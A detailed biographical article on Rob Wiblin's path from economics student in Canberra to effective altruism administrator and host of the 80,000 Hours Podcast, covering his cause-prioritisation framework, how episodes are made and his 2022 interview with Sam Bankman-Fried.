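# Rob Wiblin's career, from economics student in Australia to host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast

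## Studies in Australia, government economics and the route into effective altruism

Rob Wiblin, an Australian who trained as an economist, hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, a series of long interviews about the world's most pressing problems and how people can use their careers to work on them. He launched the show in 2017, and 80,000 Hours, the nonprofit that produces it, now lists two other hosts.

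All of Wiblin's employers since 2012 have been part of effective altruism, a project and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then tries to do it. Wiblin sees it more as a question than as a set of beliefs. In *Robert Wright on using cognitive empathy to save the world*, a conversation with an American journalist that both men released on their podcasts, he said this makes it hard to explain, because people expect an ideology to have fixed beliefs. People in the movement answer the question differently, with some funding health programmes in poor countries and others working on the treatment of farmed animals. Wiblin told Wright that he was most excited about improving the long-term future of humanity.

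The movement's first organisations grew out of a small circle in Oxford. Giving What We Can asks its members to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. According to Philosophy Now's *The Philosophy of Giving*, its website had tools for working out how much a person would give over a lifetime and how much good the money could do, and it recommended charities based on research. 80,000 Hours, which William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded in 2011, researches which careers do the most good. Its name refers to the approximate number of hours in a career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

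By the summer of 2011 the people running the two groups thought they would have to professionalise to grow faster. One of them recalls in *Why I give* that they registered both as one organisation, for flexibility and efficiency, after a very long argument over what to call it. This organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), was an umbrella charity that hired its first paid staff in the summer of 2012. The movement got its name from the same process. Wiblin recalls that the founders drew up dozens of options and held a straw poll.

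### Two degrees and three government jobs

Wiblin spent six years at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, completing two degrees and then honours, an extra year of more advanced study. ANU's *Robert Wiblin*, an alumni profile from the period when he was running CEA, gives the degrees as a Bachelor of Economics with honours and a Bachelor of Science, both dated 2012. The science was genetics. (When Giving What We Can introduced him to its readers as a new employee, it credited him with honours in both subjects; the university attaches them to economics alone.)

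80,000 Hours' *Author archive* adds that he graduated top of his class, without specifying which class, and that he was Young Alumnus of the Year in 2015. By then he had been in Oxford for more than two years. Giving What We Can's short biography, *Rob Wiblin*, lists the award before his government jobs, which could suggest that ANU gave it to him soon after he graduated.

A National Undergraduate Scholarship meant that he did not need a job until late in the degree. In ANU's interview *Rob Wiblin*, he attributed much of his later progress to spending the free time this gave him reading constantly online. One year he joined every political club on campus to meet people who liked to argue and held a wide range of views, and they sent one another links on philosophy, economics and science.

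He also edited the student newspaper, Woroni. Its *Past Editors* lists him and Tully Fletcher as the only editors for 2008. Since 2011 a board of eight has done the job. Wiblin remembered having to find 16 pages worth printing every two weeks while studying full time, sell the advertising that paid for them, and stay up all night adding and cutting words until the articles fitted. He said it taught him to write and edit quickly and made him more ambitious.

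According to ANU, Wiblin worked at the Department of Innovation and the Treasury while still a student, then joined the Productivity Commission's graduate programme as a research economist. The Treasury advises the Australian government on the budget, taxation and the wider economy. The Productivity Commission publicly studies particular industries and policies and recommends reforms, which ministers may accept or ignore. Later biographies summarise all three jobs as work as a research economist in "various Australian Government agencies". This is accurate enough, though he held two of the jobs as a student and the third lasted little more than a year at most.

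Wiblin's first assignment at the Commission was demand management in electricity networks. A network has to carry the highest load of the year, which may come on a few very hot afternoons when most households run their air conditioning at once. The company that owns the network builds lines and substations for those hours, and customers pay for them all year. Demand management means persuading some customers to use less power at the peak, either by charging more for it then or by paying people to let the company turn their appliances down. If enough of them agree, the company can delay building another substation.

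Economists usually judge whether that is worth doing by comparing the estimated cost of the postponed construction with the cost of new meters, the payments to customers and the discomfort of a warmer house. It is often harder to explain why, if the saving is real, companies have not already made it. One possible reason is that regulators let them earn a return on what they build, which leaves them little incentive to build less. ANU's profile gives the subject of Wiblin's work but none of its findings, so it is unknown how much he contributed to any recommendation.

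### Singer, fair trade and the price of a life

Wiblin was interested in ethics before he studied economics. 80,000 Hours' *Rob Wiblin on how he ended up the way he is* introduces an interview by his childhood friend Misha Saul and describes the two as teenagers obsessed with philosophy who fought over the merits of total utilitarianism. This is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, counting equally everybody who will ever live, so that an extra person with a good life makes the world better. The blurb directly links this obsession to Wiblin's job at 80,000 Hours, but it is light-hearted and was written long afterwards.

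Wiblin himself gives more weight to reading. He told Wright that he read a lot of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer in the early to mid 2000s, and that he is "really on board with" Singer's moral philosophy of reducing suffering and increasing wellbeing as much as we can.

Singer's best-known argument comes from his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". A passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Wading in will ruin the passer-by's clothes, but hardly anyone thinks that is a reason to walk on. Singer draws a general principle from this case: if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He holds that neither the child's distance from us nor the number of other people who could help makes a moral difference. On this view, someone who spends money on luxuries when it could save a distant child is acting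 like a passer-by who leaves the child to drown. According to WellBeing's *Effective altruism*, Singer wrote that people should give at least until giving more would begin to cause serious suffering to themselves and their dependants.

Many people find Singer's argument interesting but carry on as before. Wiblin thinks the people who end up in effective altruism are those it keeps bothering. In *Getting inspired by cost effective giving*, a philosopher describes meeting Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, in an Oxford graveyard in May 2009. The philosopher had seen the same pattern among colleagues, almost all of whom agreed that Singer was right, though none really lived by it.

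The argument also assumes that the donation will work, and this factual premise interested Wiblin most. A donor to a distant charity usually cannot see that a gift will work, as someone at the pond can see that wading in will. If the charity achieves nothing, the comparison fails, however sound the ethics. Before he left Australia, Wiblin spoke to Myriam Robin for *Effectively altruistic*, her report for the business site SmartCompany. He said that Singer and others had done much to push the moral case for giving, but that even people who accepted it had neglected effectiveness, and many charities in the developing world could not rigorously demonstrate their impact. Moving money from projects that did nothing to projects that saved lives cheaply would do a lot of good without anyone giving more.

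A couple of years later, Wiblin told ANU that giving $3,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets, would prevent one young child's death, according to an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The same sum would treat about 6,000 schoolchildren for intestinal worms.

Wiblin was already checking whether good intentions work when he was an undergraduate. He told Wright that he had argued then that fair trade, a popular cause, had serious problems and was probably not a very effective way to help people. Under fair trade schemes, buyers pay extra for goods whose producers meet certain standards of pay. Wiblin did not go through the details, but Wright had just summarised a version of the case from MacAskill, which is that the schemes can draw work away from countries with lower wages, where people who lose a badly paid job may find only a worse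 one. Neither man offered evidence for this argument in the conversation. Wiblin called himself fairly favourable to markets and added that people in effective altruism disagree widely on economic policy.

Singer also writes about the suffering of animals in factory farms, and Wiblin was reading about that too. In undated forum comments under the user name RobertWiblin, he wrote that suffering and pleasure matter wherever they occur, "whether in humans or mice". He thought a more sophisticated brain should count for more, but less than in proportion to its number of neurons, because simpler animals probably devote a larger share of their brains to processing sensations and generating experience. He said he would love someone to check this.

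Wiblin combined economics and moral philosophy most clearly in a post called "The principle of 'altruistic arbitrage'". In finance, arbitrage means making a guaranteed profit by trading assets at mismatched prices. These opportunities disappear quickly because every investor wants money and rushes to take them. Wiblin argued that donors, by contrast, disagree about whom to help and how, so a very good opportunity can remain open because few people care about those it would benefit. He advised readers to look for groups that they care about and most others ignore, and for methods that others are biased against, such as those with a small chance of a very large result. The groups he suggested were animals, especially wild ones, and people who do not yet exist. The same reasoning made him sceptical of mainstream political activism, where many people are already pushing for the same thing.

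Readers objected to the word "arbitrage" because an arbitrage is free of risk and costs nothing, and no charity is like that. Wiblin admitted that he was twisting the term and restated his point more plainly, arguing that each further bit of good of a given kind costs more than the last, so donors get more for their money by funding things that they value and other donors do not. A more fundamental objection was that a skilled investor's profits become capital for the next investment, while saving a life this year does not fund saving another, so success does not give the best altruists more resources as it does the best investors.

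### The move to Oxford

For most of these years there was no effective altruism movement to join. Wiblin told Wright that many people online were asking how to do the most good, and that they later gathered around the term "effective altruism". By 2012 some of them were hiring.

Accounts of how Wiblin got the job differ. ANU says CEA "head-hunted" him to do research within a year of his joining the Productivity Commission. Wiblin says he applied to work at 80,000 Hours and its associated projects in 2012, when they were very new. Both could be true if someone at CEA encouraged him to apply. But Wiblin's account seems more reliable, because he was describing something he had done himself, while ANU was celebrating a graduate and does not say who approached him. He also told ANU's interviewer that he danced around his room when he got the phone call offering him the job, which fits an application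 better.

According to Robin's report, written before the move, Wiblin was to become research director at 80,000 Hours "from September". The year must be 2012, since CEA had no paid staff before that summer and *Interview with Brian Tomasik* (Wiblin, 2012), dated 10 November, already gives his title as research director. That interview, with an essayist on how to reduce suffering, is also the earliest dated piece of his writing on these subjects found so far. No dated blog or forum post from his government years has turned up.

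According to Robin's report, just before Wiblin left he was drawn to what he called professional philanthropy, which means taking a highly paid job in order to give the money away. If you take a job at a charity, you fill a place that someone almost as good would have filled, so your contribution is only the difference between the two of you. If you go into finance and donate part of your salary, the charity can hire that other person and perhaps two more. The argument holds only if the charity is short of money rather than capable staff, and if the banker keeps giving. Years later, Wright quoted an old line about public servants in Washington who came to do good and stayed to do well, and doubted that the banker would keep giving.

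Wiblin also had a list of questions for the new job. Should a donor give now, or invest the money and wait for better information? Is it better to fight poverty directly, pay for research into new technology, or work on climate change? How do you get other people to give to charities that work? He told Robin he would first have to decide which of these questions mattered most.

The day before his flight to Britain, Wiblin gave away everything that would not fit in a suitcase. A youth mobility agreement between Britain and Australia, open to people who applied before they turned 30, made Australians easier for British employers to hire than anyone else from outside the European Union.

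## Running a charity and comparing careers, 2012–2017

Wiblin's first job in Oxford was as director of research at Giving What We Can, not the job at 80,000 Hours that Robin had announced. MacAskill introduced him as new to the role, and as one of the organisation's three paid staff, when its blog opened on 28 September 2012. Both groups belonged to CEA, so the plan may have changed before Wiblin arrived, or Robin may have confused the two. Wiblin still had the title the following summer, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Giving What We Can on June 19, 2013* (2013).

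By September 2014 he was managing the whole of CEA. ANU says only that he was promoted "quickly", but it was probably by the spring of 2014, because 80,000 Hours (2014) told donors to send him their questions in a finance report with figures up to April. ANU calls him executive director and 80,000 Hours later called him CEO, but both titles refer to the same job.

The research Wiblin directed at Giving What We Can was moving away from studying individual charities. Giving What We Can's *Our research goals for the next few months* (2012), published that December, announced an experiment with fewer in-depth evaluations, because they took a great deal of time and GiveWell had already investigated two of the charities that Giving What We Can recommended. The team expected research on methods to be more useful for each hour of work. It planned papers on whether to give now or later, which Wiblin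 had wondered about before leaving Australia, and on how to make estimates when many things are uncertain at once. It chose among 11 research areas by rating each on criteria such as the value of the answer, how hard it would be to make progress and the staff's own interest. Wiblin later helped develop a more formal version of this exercise for whole careers.

As executive director, he advised wealthy donors on where to give and briefed experts on which changes to British policy would most improve people's wellbeing. According to ANU, CEA had 11 staff and 800 people had taken the Giving What We Can pledge. Much of the work was administrative. The central team was Wiblin, one assistant and a long-term intern, and Wiblin handled management, fundraising and operations.

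He told ANU that the movement had many people with ideas for new projects and many donors who wanted to fund them, but that legal and logistical hurdles stopped most of the projects from starting. He expected to spend his career connecting the two groups. He also mentioned two alternatives, which were speaking tours and media appearances, or a postgraduate degree in economics followed by a job at a new think tank.

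Wiblin was also secretary of the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities that help animals. Its *Board of Directors Meeting* (2014) lists him and Peter Singer among the members absent on 21 December. The charity was very small and had started that month with $21,628, about three months' expenses. One of its projects was to compare how much different species can suffer, including whether brain size matters, the question Wiblin took up in his forum comments. The project was on hold until qualified volunteers came forward.

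### A vacancy at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours' *Mid-year review September 2014* (2014) reported that the organisation's main problem was its failure to find someone to lead its research. It had enough money, with about £160,000, or 16 months' spending. But it wanted someone of a co-founder's standard who could define the research programme and then run it, because an ordinary employee could only carry out an agenda that somebody else had defined. It had given two people trials, one as an intern and one working remotely, and neither trial had succeeded.

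Wiblin then advertised the job himself, as one of five openings in a notice for CEA with a deadline of 5 December (Wiblin, 2014). Another was his old post at Giving What We Can. He offered $1,000 to anyone who introduced a new person whom CEA hired.

In 2015 he took the 80,000 Hours job. 80,000 Hours (2016) called him "the perfect person for the role" but did not explain why he had given up running CEA for it. The 2014 review, which had asked for someone the team already trusted, suggests why 80,000 Hours would want him. Wiblin had directed research at a sister organisation and managed the staff the two organisations shared.

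Wiblin joined 80,000 Hours during an unsettled year. From June to September 2015, the team was in the San Francisco Bay Area for Y Combinator, a programme that trains and invests in start-ups. It decided there to prioritise online content over one-to-one coaching, because articles could reach far more people. The web engineer left unexpectedly, a senior appointment quickly failed, and MacAskill stopped working on 80,000 Hours to teach and to run the rest of CEA. The organisation hired nobody between September and March, and its core team became Todd, Wiblin and a colleague who had run the coaching.

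This small team produced a career quiz, a tool for comparing options and a guide of eight core articles, each about 3,000 words. It also kept advising people in person. It ran a new four-hour workshop 13 times for more than 250 people, and the workshop changed more plans than individual coaching had.

### Counting changed careers

80,000 Hours measured its effect by counting the changes readers made to their career plans and weighting them by expected impact. Every week, staff checked the new plan changes and rated each one 0.1, 1 or 10.

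In the year to May 2016, the weighted total of plan changes rose by 230%. Spending rose by 60%, from £113,117 to £181,630, mainly because of the move to California and higher salaries. The cost per weighted change fell from £730 to £354. Dividing spending by this cost gives about 155 weighted changes in the earlier year and 513 in the later one. The accounts were not yet final, and a fuller check was due in the next annual review.

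The ratings were staff predictions about the value of their own work, and they were based on career plans that people might not carry out. In one example, 80,000 Hours expected four people to earn over $1 million a year each and give away at least a quarter. It assumed that they would keep this up for four extra years and that its advice had made this 30% more likely, which comes to $1.2 million in extra donations. If the advice had made it only 10% more likely, the figure would be $400,000. Nobody could observe what the four would have done without the advice. The count also excludes readers who changed course without telling the organisation, and the cost leaves out the time that readers spent.

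It is also impossible to say how much of the improvement was due to Wiblin. 80,000 Hours attributed the lower cost to its new online content, which turned more visitors into newsletter subscribers and led more of those subscribers to change their plans. That content required writing, design and publicity as well as research, and MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* came out in the same year. Wiblin's main article on method appeared only in April 2016, too late to explain much of the rise.

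### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

That article was *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which 80,000 Hours credits to Wiblin and last updated in October 2019. It is about choosing a problem to work on, which 80,000 Hours thought might be the biggest factor in how much good a career does. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the first version of the framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. 80,000 Hours particularly acknowledged the work of one of them, Owen Cotton-Barratt.

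The aim is to estimate how much good one more person, or one more dollar, would do. This is hard to guess directly, so the method splits it into three quantities that multiply together:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The first term is scale, or how much better the world would be without the problem. The second is solvability, the share of the problem that doubling the effort on it would solve. The last is neglectedness, the percentage by which one more person increases that effort, which is 10% in a field of ten people but only 0.01% in a field of 10,000. When the terms are multiplied, the share solved and the percentage increase cancel out, leaving the good done by one more person.

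They did not always cancel this way, because solvability was a qualitative rating until 80,000 Hours rewrote the method. It explained the change in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017).

The scores are logarithmic because problems differ so widely, and every two points represent a factor of ten. This lets users add scores instead of multiplying quantities. The hardest part is putting different kinds of benefit on one scale. In the article's table, a 1% reduction in the risk of human extinction scores 14 for scale, the same as a billion extra years of healthy life each year. The article describes these exchange rates as extremely uncertain and dependent on people's values. Its own rates reflect longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

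Neglectedness matters because, as Wiblin argued in his post on altruistic arbitrage, good opportunities stay open where few other people care to take them. But people may also neglect a problem for a good reason, such as that it is hopeless.

Wiblin applied the method to the risk that highly capable AI systems would pursue goals their designers did not intend. The profile by Wiblin (2017), *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, drew on conversations with researchers and a major donor, the kind of research interview that later became a podcast. It gave these scores:

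| Factor | Estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1–10% chance of a serious catastrophe within 100 years | 15 out of 16 |
| Neglectedness | About $10 million of funding a year | 8 out of 12 |
| Solvability | Doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1% | 4 out of 8 |

The total is 27. If the risk is 3%, roughly the middle of Wiblin's range on a logarithmic scale, doubling the effort would reduce it by a hundredth, or 0.03 percentage points. The neglectedness table treats $10 million a year as equivalent to about 100 full-time workers, so doubling the effort would take another 100. Each would be responsible for 0.0003 percentage points, or about one chance in 300,000 of preventing the catastrophe. This tiny chance still scores highly because the catastrophe would be so large. The scale score depends on the extinction column of the table, so the calculation assumes that a "serious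 catastrophe" would be about as bad as extinction.

Wiblin (2016), in *Health in poor countries problem profile*, rated health in poor countries in words, but his figures can be scored with the same tables. Easily preventable diseases take away 200 to 500 million years of healthy life annually, which gives a scale score of about 13. Spending of about $300 billion a year gives a neglectedness score of 0, the lowest possible. Even with the maximum solvability score of 8, the total would be 21, six points below AI, which means a thousand times less good per person. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports a more than thousandfold gap in the 2016 scores.

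AI's lead here comes mostly from neglectedness, where its advantage is eight points, compared with two on scale. The profile estimated 2017 spending at $9 million. Rachel Sadoff objected in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* that spending in another field is a poor guide to whether that is too little. But the neglectedness score depends only on how much an extra dollar adds to the existing effort, not on how much money the problem needs. Her stronger objection is that a hypothetical catastrophe can have only a hypothetical price. Nobody had a track record from which to calculate that doubling the effort would remove 1% of the risk. If the true figure were 0.1%, each person would achieve a tenth as much.

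Solvability is also difficult to judge for familiar problems. In the profile *Smoking in the developing world*, Wiblin (2016) reported that raising the price of tobacco by 10% through taxes cuts consumption by about 4% and brings in government revenue. Although this remedy was well understood, he rated the problem as fairly intractable for political reasons. Tobacco companies and many smokers resist such taxes, and in China the state sells all the tobacco and gets 7–10% of central government revenue from smoking.

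People who accept the three factors can still rank problems differently. In *Best problems to work on?*, a post on his blog, the researcher Anders Sandberg plotted 80,000 Hours' scores and then proposed other priorities. He chose ageing as one of them, partly because laboratory results had made it look more solvable. Wiblin's framework article uses ageing as an example of a large, neglected problem that many scientists think is very hard to solve. Sandberg ranked nuclear war first among threats to humanity's survival, followed by biotechnology and then AI.

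The framework article acknowledges most of these weaknesses. It warns that a narrowly defined problem, such as malaria, can look more pressing than a broad one, such as global health, because somebody has picked out the best part. It advises treating a gap of three points or less as a close call. The scores imply that working on some problems is 10,000 times more effective than working on others, which 80,000 Hours does not believe. When forum user OmariZi asked about the rankings, the reply was that they rest partly on an overall judgement.

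### The 2016 talk on long-term effects

Extinction dominates the scale scores because future generations count for so much. In a 2016 talk, Wiblin examined the case for giving them this weight. He began by warning that the talk might be demoralising.

Wiblin started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nearly all the matter and energy in the universe currently produces nothing of value, and that a civilisation that put it to good use could do trillions of times more good than is possible on Earth today. Wiblin thought this likely, but his main conclusion did not depend on it. He guessed that if more than ten generations are still to come, our actions' effects on them probably outweigh the effects on people now alive, even though the effects on future generations are harder to predict.

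Wiblin questioned a common assumption in effective altruism, that reducing poverty and improving health and education would also help the distant future because richer and better educated people would cope better with whatever happened. He agreed that such progress helps against natural threats such as asteroids and pandemics, but he thought most serious threats come from people, who can use greater power to do harm as well as good. The Soviet Union's rapid industrialisation, for example, lifted millions out of unproductive farm work, but it also gave Stalin a powerful economy and helped the country build nuclear weapons soon after the United States did.

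Faster growth makes humanity safer if the danger lies in the period between inventing a weapon and learning to control it, because faster progress shortens that period. But slower progress is safer if the danger comes from change outpacing our ability to prepare. Wiblin did not claim to know which effect is larger. He suggested speeding up the things that are most useful to have early and least likely to backfire, such as international peace, better forecasting in government, ways to make AI systems act in human interests, and concern for the welfare of all. He said reducing poverty was probably still good, but perhaps less good than it looked, and it already took up more than half of the movement's effort.

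The argument depends on predicting whether an action will make the future better or worse. Wiblin accepted this, saying that if we cannot do so even on the balance of probability, the action is probably not very valuable. He had little evidence for particular priorities. He favoured better moral attitudes because he found it harder to see how they could backfire than how growth could, but failing to think of a danger is weak evidence that there is none. When an audience member asked why improving people's intelligence biologically was more promising than educating them, he said he had copied the point from Bostrom and was "not entirely sure what the logic is".

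## How the podcast began and how an interview is made

By 2017, Wiblin's research job involved constantly interviewing people who worked on the problems that 80,000 Hours recommended. He thought this was the only way to learn the most relevant things about a field, such as what a newcomer should do. But he then had to condense each conversation into an article, which he found laborious. He decided to publish the recordings instead, and says the podcast was "born primarily out of laziness".

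He told this story to two Georgetown University students, who interviewed him and the show's producer, Keiran Harris, for a podcast of their own. 80,000 Hours (2022) released the conversation on 28 February 2022. Both men were talking to admirers about their own work, but they were frank about its faults.

The first episode came out in June 2017, according to the EA Forum. Wiblin interviewed Miles Brundage, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, about AI policy. Wiblin also published his profile of the risks from AI that year. A reader persuaded by the profile would next want to know how to get into the field, and Brundage already worked in it.

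Wiblin made the first episodes alone. Harris joined about 14 episodes in, when Benjamin Todd asked him to help. Harris was then copy-editing for the website and had no experience of podcasts. He had been a professional poker player and had dropped out of a graduate psychology programme. He became the show's producer and editor, and his author page at 80,000 Hours lists 204 of its episodes up to November 2024.

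### From choosing a guest to the final cut

Harris thinks the choice of guest matters far more than anything else. An episode can still work if it has dull sections or technical problems, but not if the guest explains things badly or has little to say. He advises new podcasters who have two hours of someone's time to consider using 20 minutes of it for a test call.

At the start of each quarter, he and Wiblin decide which topics to cover. They want most episodes to stay interesting for at least a year and perhaps five, so they usually ignore the news. COVID-19 was an exception, and they made several quick episodes about it. They also avoid politicians, who Wiblin thinks are too well trained in caution, and people who run organisations that have to satisfy many interests. He would rather wait until these people resign or retire and can speak freely.

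Wiblin's own views also limit his choice of guests. He said he would like to interview more people who argue against markets, but struggles to pick them because he rarely finds such arguments persuasive. One exception was the economist Mushtaq Khan, whom he found compelling even though Khan favours more government intervention than Wiblin does.

Wiblin often prepares five to ten pages of questions that he never asks. He and Harris try not to repeat what a guest has said elsewhere. If an author is promoting a book, the two of them let other shows go first and respond to those interviews, or open the episode with a recorded lecture that covers the basics. Wiblin also asks for suggestions on the EA Forum, as he did before interviewing Jan Leike, who was then co-leading a new safety project at OpenAI.

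He has learned to ask questions that a guest can probably answer. People who work on animal rights have wanted him to ask exactly how much weight each species should get. He said he would have asked this in his first few interviews, before he realised that people do not know the answer just because they work in a nearby field. Harris warns that an interviewer who has read five of the guest's papers may ask questions that nobody else can follow, so he suggests writing down the questions that come to mind before starting to read.

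Guests can see the questions in advance and remove any they dislike. Wiblin discourages them from using notes during the recording, because people who look at text start to sound as if they are lecturing. Without notes they hesitate more, but he finds them more fluent and engaging.

The finished interviews often last three hours or more. One reason is that many guests have a rehearsed hour of material, and by the third hour they have to say something new. Wiblin also argues that a few long interviews are a better use of time than many short ones, because reading a guest's work, agreeing a date and setting up a microphone take about as long for a 20-minute interview as for a four-hour one. This saves time for the producers but not for listeners, some of whom have written in to ask for a half-hour show.

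After the recording, guests can read a transcript, cut whatever they like and re-record sections. An audio engineer, Ben Cordell, removes filler words and false starts. Harris then cuts the questions that led nowhere and moves the most engaging section to the beginning, even if it came three hours in. He dislikes hearing anyone refer back to an earlier answer because it makes the sections harder to rearrange. The writer Cal Newport recorded for two hours and needed almost no cuts, but other guests have recorded for ten hours or more to produce a two-hour episode. Katy Moore prepares the transcript and links, which were minimal in the early days.

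Many interviews end with a discussion, sometimes half an hour long, of what listeners could do about the problem. Wiblin said this was worth including even if only six people could use it. It would be a bad business decision for a show funded by advertising or subscriptions, because most of the audience might switch off. 80,000 Hours can include it because the show is funded by donors who want people to move into more useful work. The Brundage episode is an early example. Few listeners in 2017 could have taken a job in AI policy, but the field was small and could gain a lot from each one who did.

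Harris thinks the great majority of people listen for entertainment. He compares each episode to a raffle ticket. An episode on voting reform probably won't make someone who has never thought about the subject want to work on it, but it might.

### Compound questions and a radio voice

Harris's main complaint about Wiblin's interviewing was that he asked two questions at once, such as what a study had found and what the guest wanted to work on next. The guest then had to talk for so long that the conversation turned into a lecture. Academics and authors tend to give long speeches anyway, especially in remote interviews, where it is harder to see that the other person wants to speak. Harris asks guests to pause every couple of minutes so that Wiblin can respond, even if he only says that something is interesting. Harris also recommends using video.

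In the early episodes Wiblin was anxious and tried to sound like a radio host. Harris kept telling him to be himself, and he began to joke, swear and laugh more. As a result, he laughs even at the grimmest subjects, which occasionally puts guests off. He also talks too fast, which Harris said accounted for 30% of the show's negative feedback.

Listeners hear guests discuss the subject they know best, with their mistakes edited out, so people compare themselves with an unrealistic standard. Some new guests arrive nervous because earlier ones sounded so clever. Harris thought elitism was perhaps the most serious criticism of the show, because a listener who cannot do the work under discussion may feel worthless. His remedies were to cover a wider range of problems and to let impressive people talk about their difficulties, as a colleague had done in a popular episode on mental health.

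Wiblin was least sure how to handle disagreement. When he contradicted guests, they usually repeated their original point, so he had started objecting once, letting them reply and moving on. This saved time, but some listeners assumed that the reply had convinced him. He had never held a proper debate on the show and put this down partly to cowardice.

### The case for collaboration

Wiblin takes this approach because he wants to understand how the guest sees the world, and he treats the interview as a joint project. He thinks many people equate a serious interview with a slightly adversarial one, in which the interviewer exposes a weakness in the guest's argument or character. Guests who fear that a clumsy sentence will spread on social media have to protect themselves while explaining their ideas. If they can remove the sentence later, they can concentrate on explaining. Harris added that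 guests without this protection will be too cautious, because a bad remark could be a disaster, while speaking freely might make an interview 15% better.

After appearing on the show, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote in Econlib's *Hear Rob Wiblin* that Wiblin's interviews with thinkers were among the deepest and best prepared that anyone was doing. As a recent guest, Caplan was not a neutral judge, but he had seen the preparation first-hand. He also recommended early episodes with Philip Tetlock, Robin Hanson, Julia Galef and William MacAskill. All four are writers or academics with ideas to explain, and the method suits such guests best.

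Wiblin agreed that powerful guests should sometimes face hard questions, but he suspected that his approach might work better even with Joe Biden, then the US president. Trained politicians will evade hostile questions anyway, so the interviewer may as well ask about things they are willing to discuss.

This argument is good when the aim is to learn someone's opinions, but weaker when the public needs to know what someone has done. In an ordinary interview, the audience can at least hear a politician dodge a question. On Wiblin's show, guests can strike a question beforehand or cut their answer afterwards, and Harris removes many non-answers simply because they are dull. The show therefore has to rely more on choosing trustworthy guests, and less on hard questions, than other interviews do.

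### The interview with Sam Bankman-Fried

In February 2022, Wiblin interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was worth tens of billions of dollars and planned to give nearly all of it away. Wiblin called him the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects in his introduction to the episode, which 80,000 Hours (2022) released in April. Bankman-Fried ran a large company and was lobbying politicians and regulators, so he was close to the kind of guest Wiblin usually avoided. 80,000 Hours also had a stake in his reputation. Its founders, Todd and MacAskill, had suggested that he earn money to give it away, and Wiblin had known him for years.

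Wiblin did ask some sceptical questions. He asked what useful things cryptocurrency had made possible outside finance, and Bankman-Fried conceded that there were basically no current examples. He asked whether it was bad for ordinary people to trade actively, and passed on a listener's question about whether Bankman-Fried had made his money in a way that harmed society. He also asked what could persuade people who doubted that Bankman-Fried would give the money away. Bankman-Fried told them to check again in a year. Wiblin then offered his own reason to believe him, that Bankman-Fried had no interest in fast cars or yachts.

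Wiblin's questions about how Bankman-Fried ran his business were much gentler. Many of Bankman-Fried's early colleagues had become disillusioned and left his trading firm, Alameda Research. Wiblin asked how he had coped, but not why they had left. Bankman-Fried said it had helped to understand what had gone wrong, and Wiblin did not ask what that was. He then largely skipped the recent history of FTX because other interviewers had covered it. The rule against repetition usually makes the show more original, but in this interview it led him to ask less about the company itself.

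Wiblin and Bankman-Fried also discussed the arrangement that later harmed FTX's customers. Bankman-Fried said cryptocurrency exchanges had an advantage because they could hold their customers' assets directly, without the usual chain of brokers and clearing firms. Wiblin summed this up as one intermediary instead of ten, but did not ask what would stop that intermediary from misusing the assets.

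FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. It had let Alameda use billions of dollars of customers' money, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. Six days after the filing, 80,000 Hours added a note to the transcript saying it no longer endorsed him as an example of a high-impact career. Wiblin released a spoken reaction that month, which 80,000 Hours linked to an older episode about why people should not break rules even for a good cause. According to 80,000 Hours, Wiblin recorded a new introduction to the interview on 1 December.

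### What the critics said

Much of the criticism was about risk. In the interview, Wiblin had said that people spending money on themselves should be cautious, because each extra dollar soon makes little difference to their lives. He said altruists should instead be roughly "risk neutral", choosing whatever does the most good on average, even if it will probably fail. In his description of the episode, he wrote that a donor should prefer a 10% chance of giving away $15 billion over a certainty of giving away $1 billion, because the gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average, and he called this approach "totally rational".

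The journalist Matt Yglesias objected that this presented an analytic error as sound effective altruist doctrine. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin (2022) agreed on the substance. A donor funds the best projects first, so later money does less good. Wiblin estimated that $15 billion would make funding for the niche causes Bankman-Fried favoured two to five times as large, and said he would lean towards the certain $1 billion. Offered a choice between $1 million and a 10% chance of $15 million, he would still gamble, because $15 million would add less than 1% to the funding of the fields he would support.

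He left out the arithmetic, which shows that the better choice depends on the size of the field. 80,000 Hours' framework implies that every doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good if solvability stays constant. On that assumption, a guaranteed $1 billion is worth about 0.34 of a doubling in a field with $3.75 billion. The extra $15 billion would multiply that field's funding by five, or 2.32 doublings, so a 10% chance of it is worth 0.23. In a field that already has $15 billion, the guaranteed gift is worth 0.09 of a doubling and the gamble 0.10. The better choice changes within Wiblin's own range, which supports his reply to Misha Yagudin, a forum user who favoured the gamble, that people could reasonably make a case for either.

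The calculation also assumes that the worst outcome is giving nothing. Wiblin pointed out that a donor who loses everything can do worse, because people have built organisations and careers on the promised money. He regretted not asking Bankman-Fried about this. He also condemned the reported misuse of other people's money as immoral and perhaps criminal, and said FTX's conduct was more than a failed bet.

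Another forum user asked how he could have published, for the sake of simplicity, a view that he now called severely misguided. Wiblin answered that he had never believed donors should be risk neutral with billions of dollars, and that "totally rational" had referred to the general practice of thinking in terms of expected value. He had been trying to explain a basic idea to listeners, almost none of whom would ever control such sums. However, his example involved billions of dollars, and his guest did control that much money. He also disclosed that colleagues rarely checked the substance of the text accompanying episodes, unlike that of the website's main articles. He concluded that he had "screwed up a bunch about this episode".

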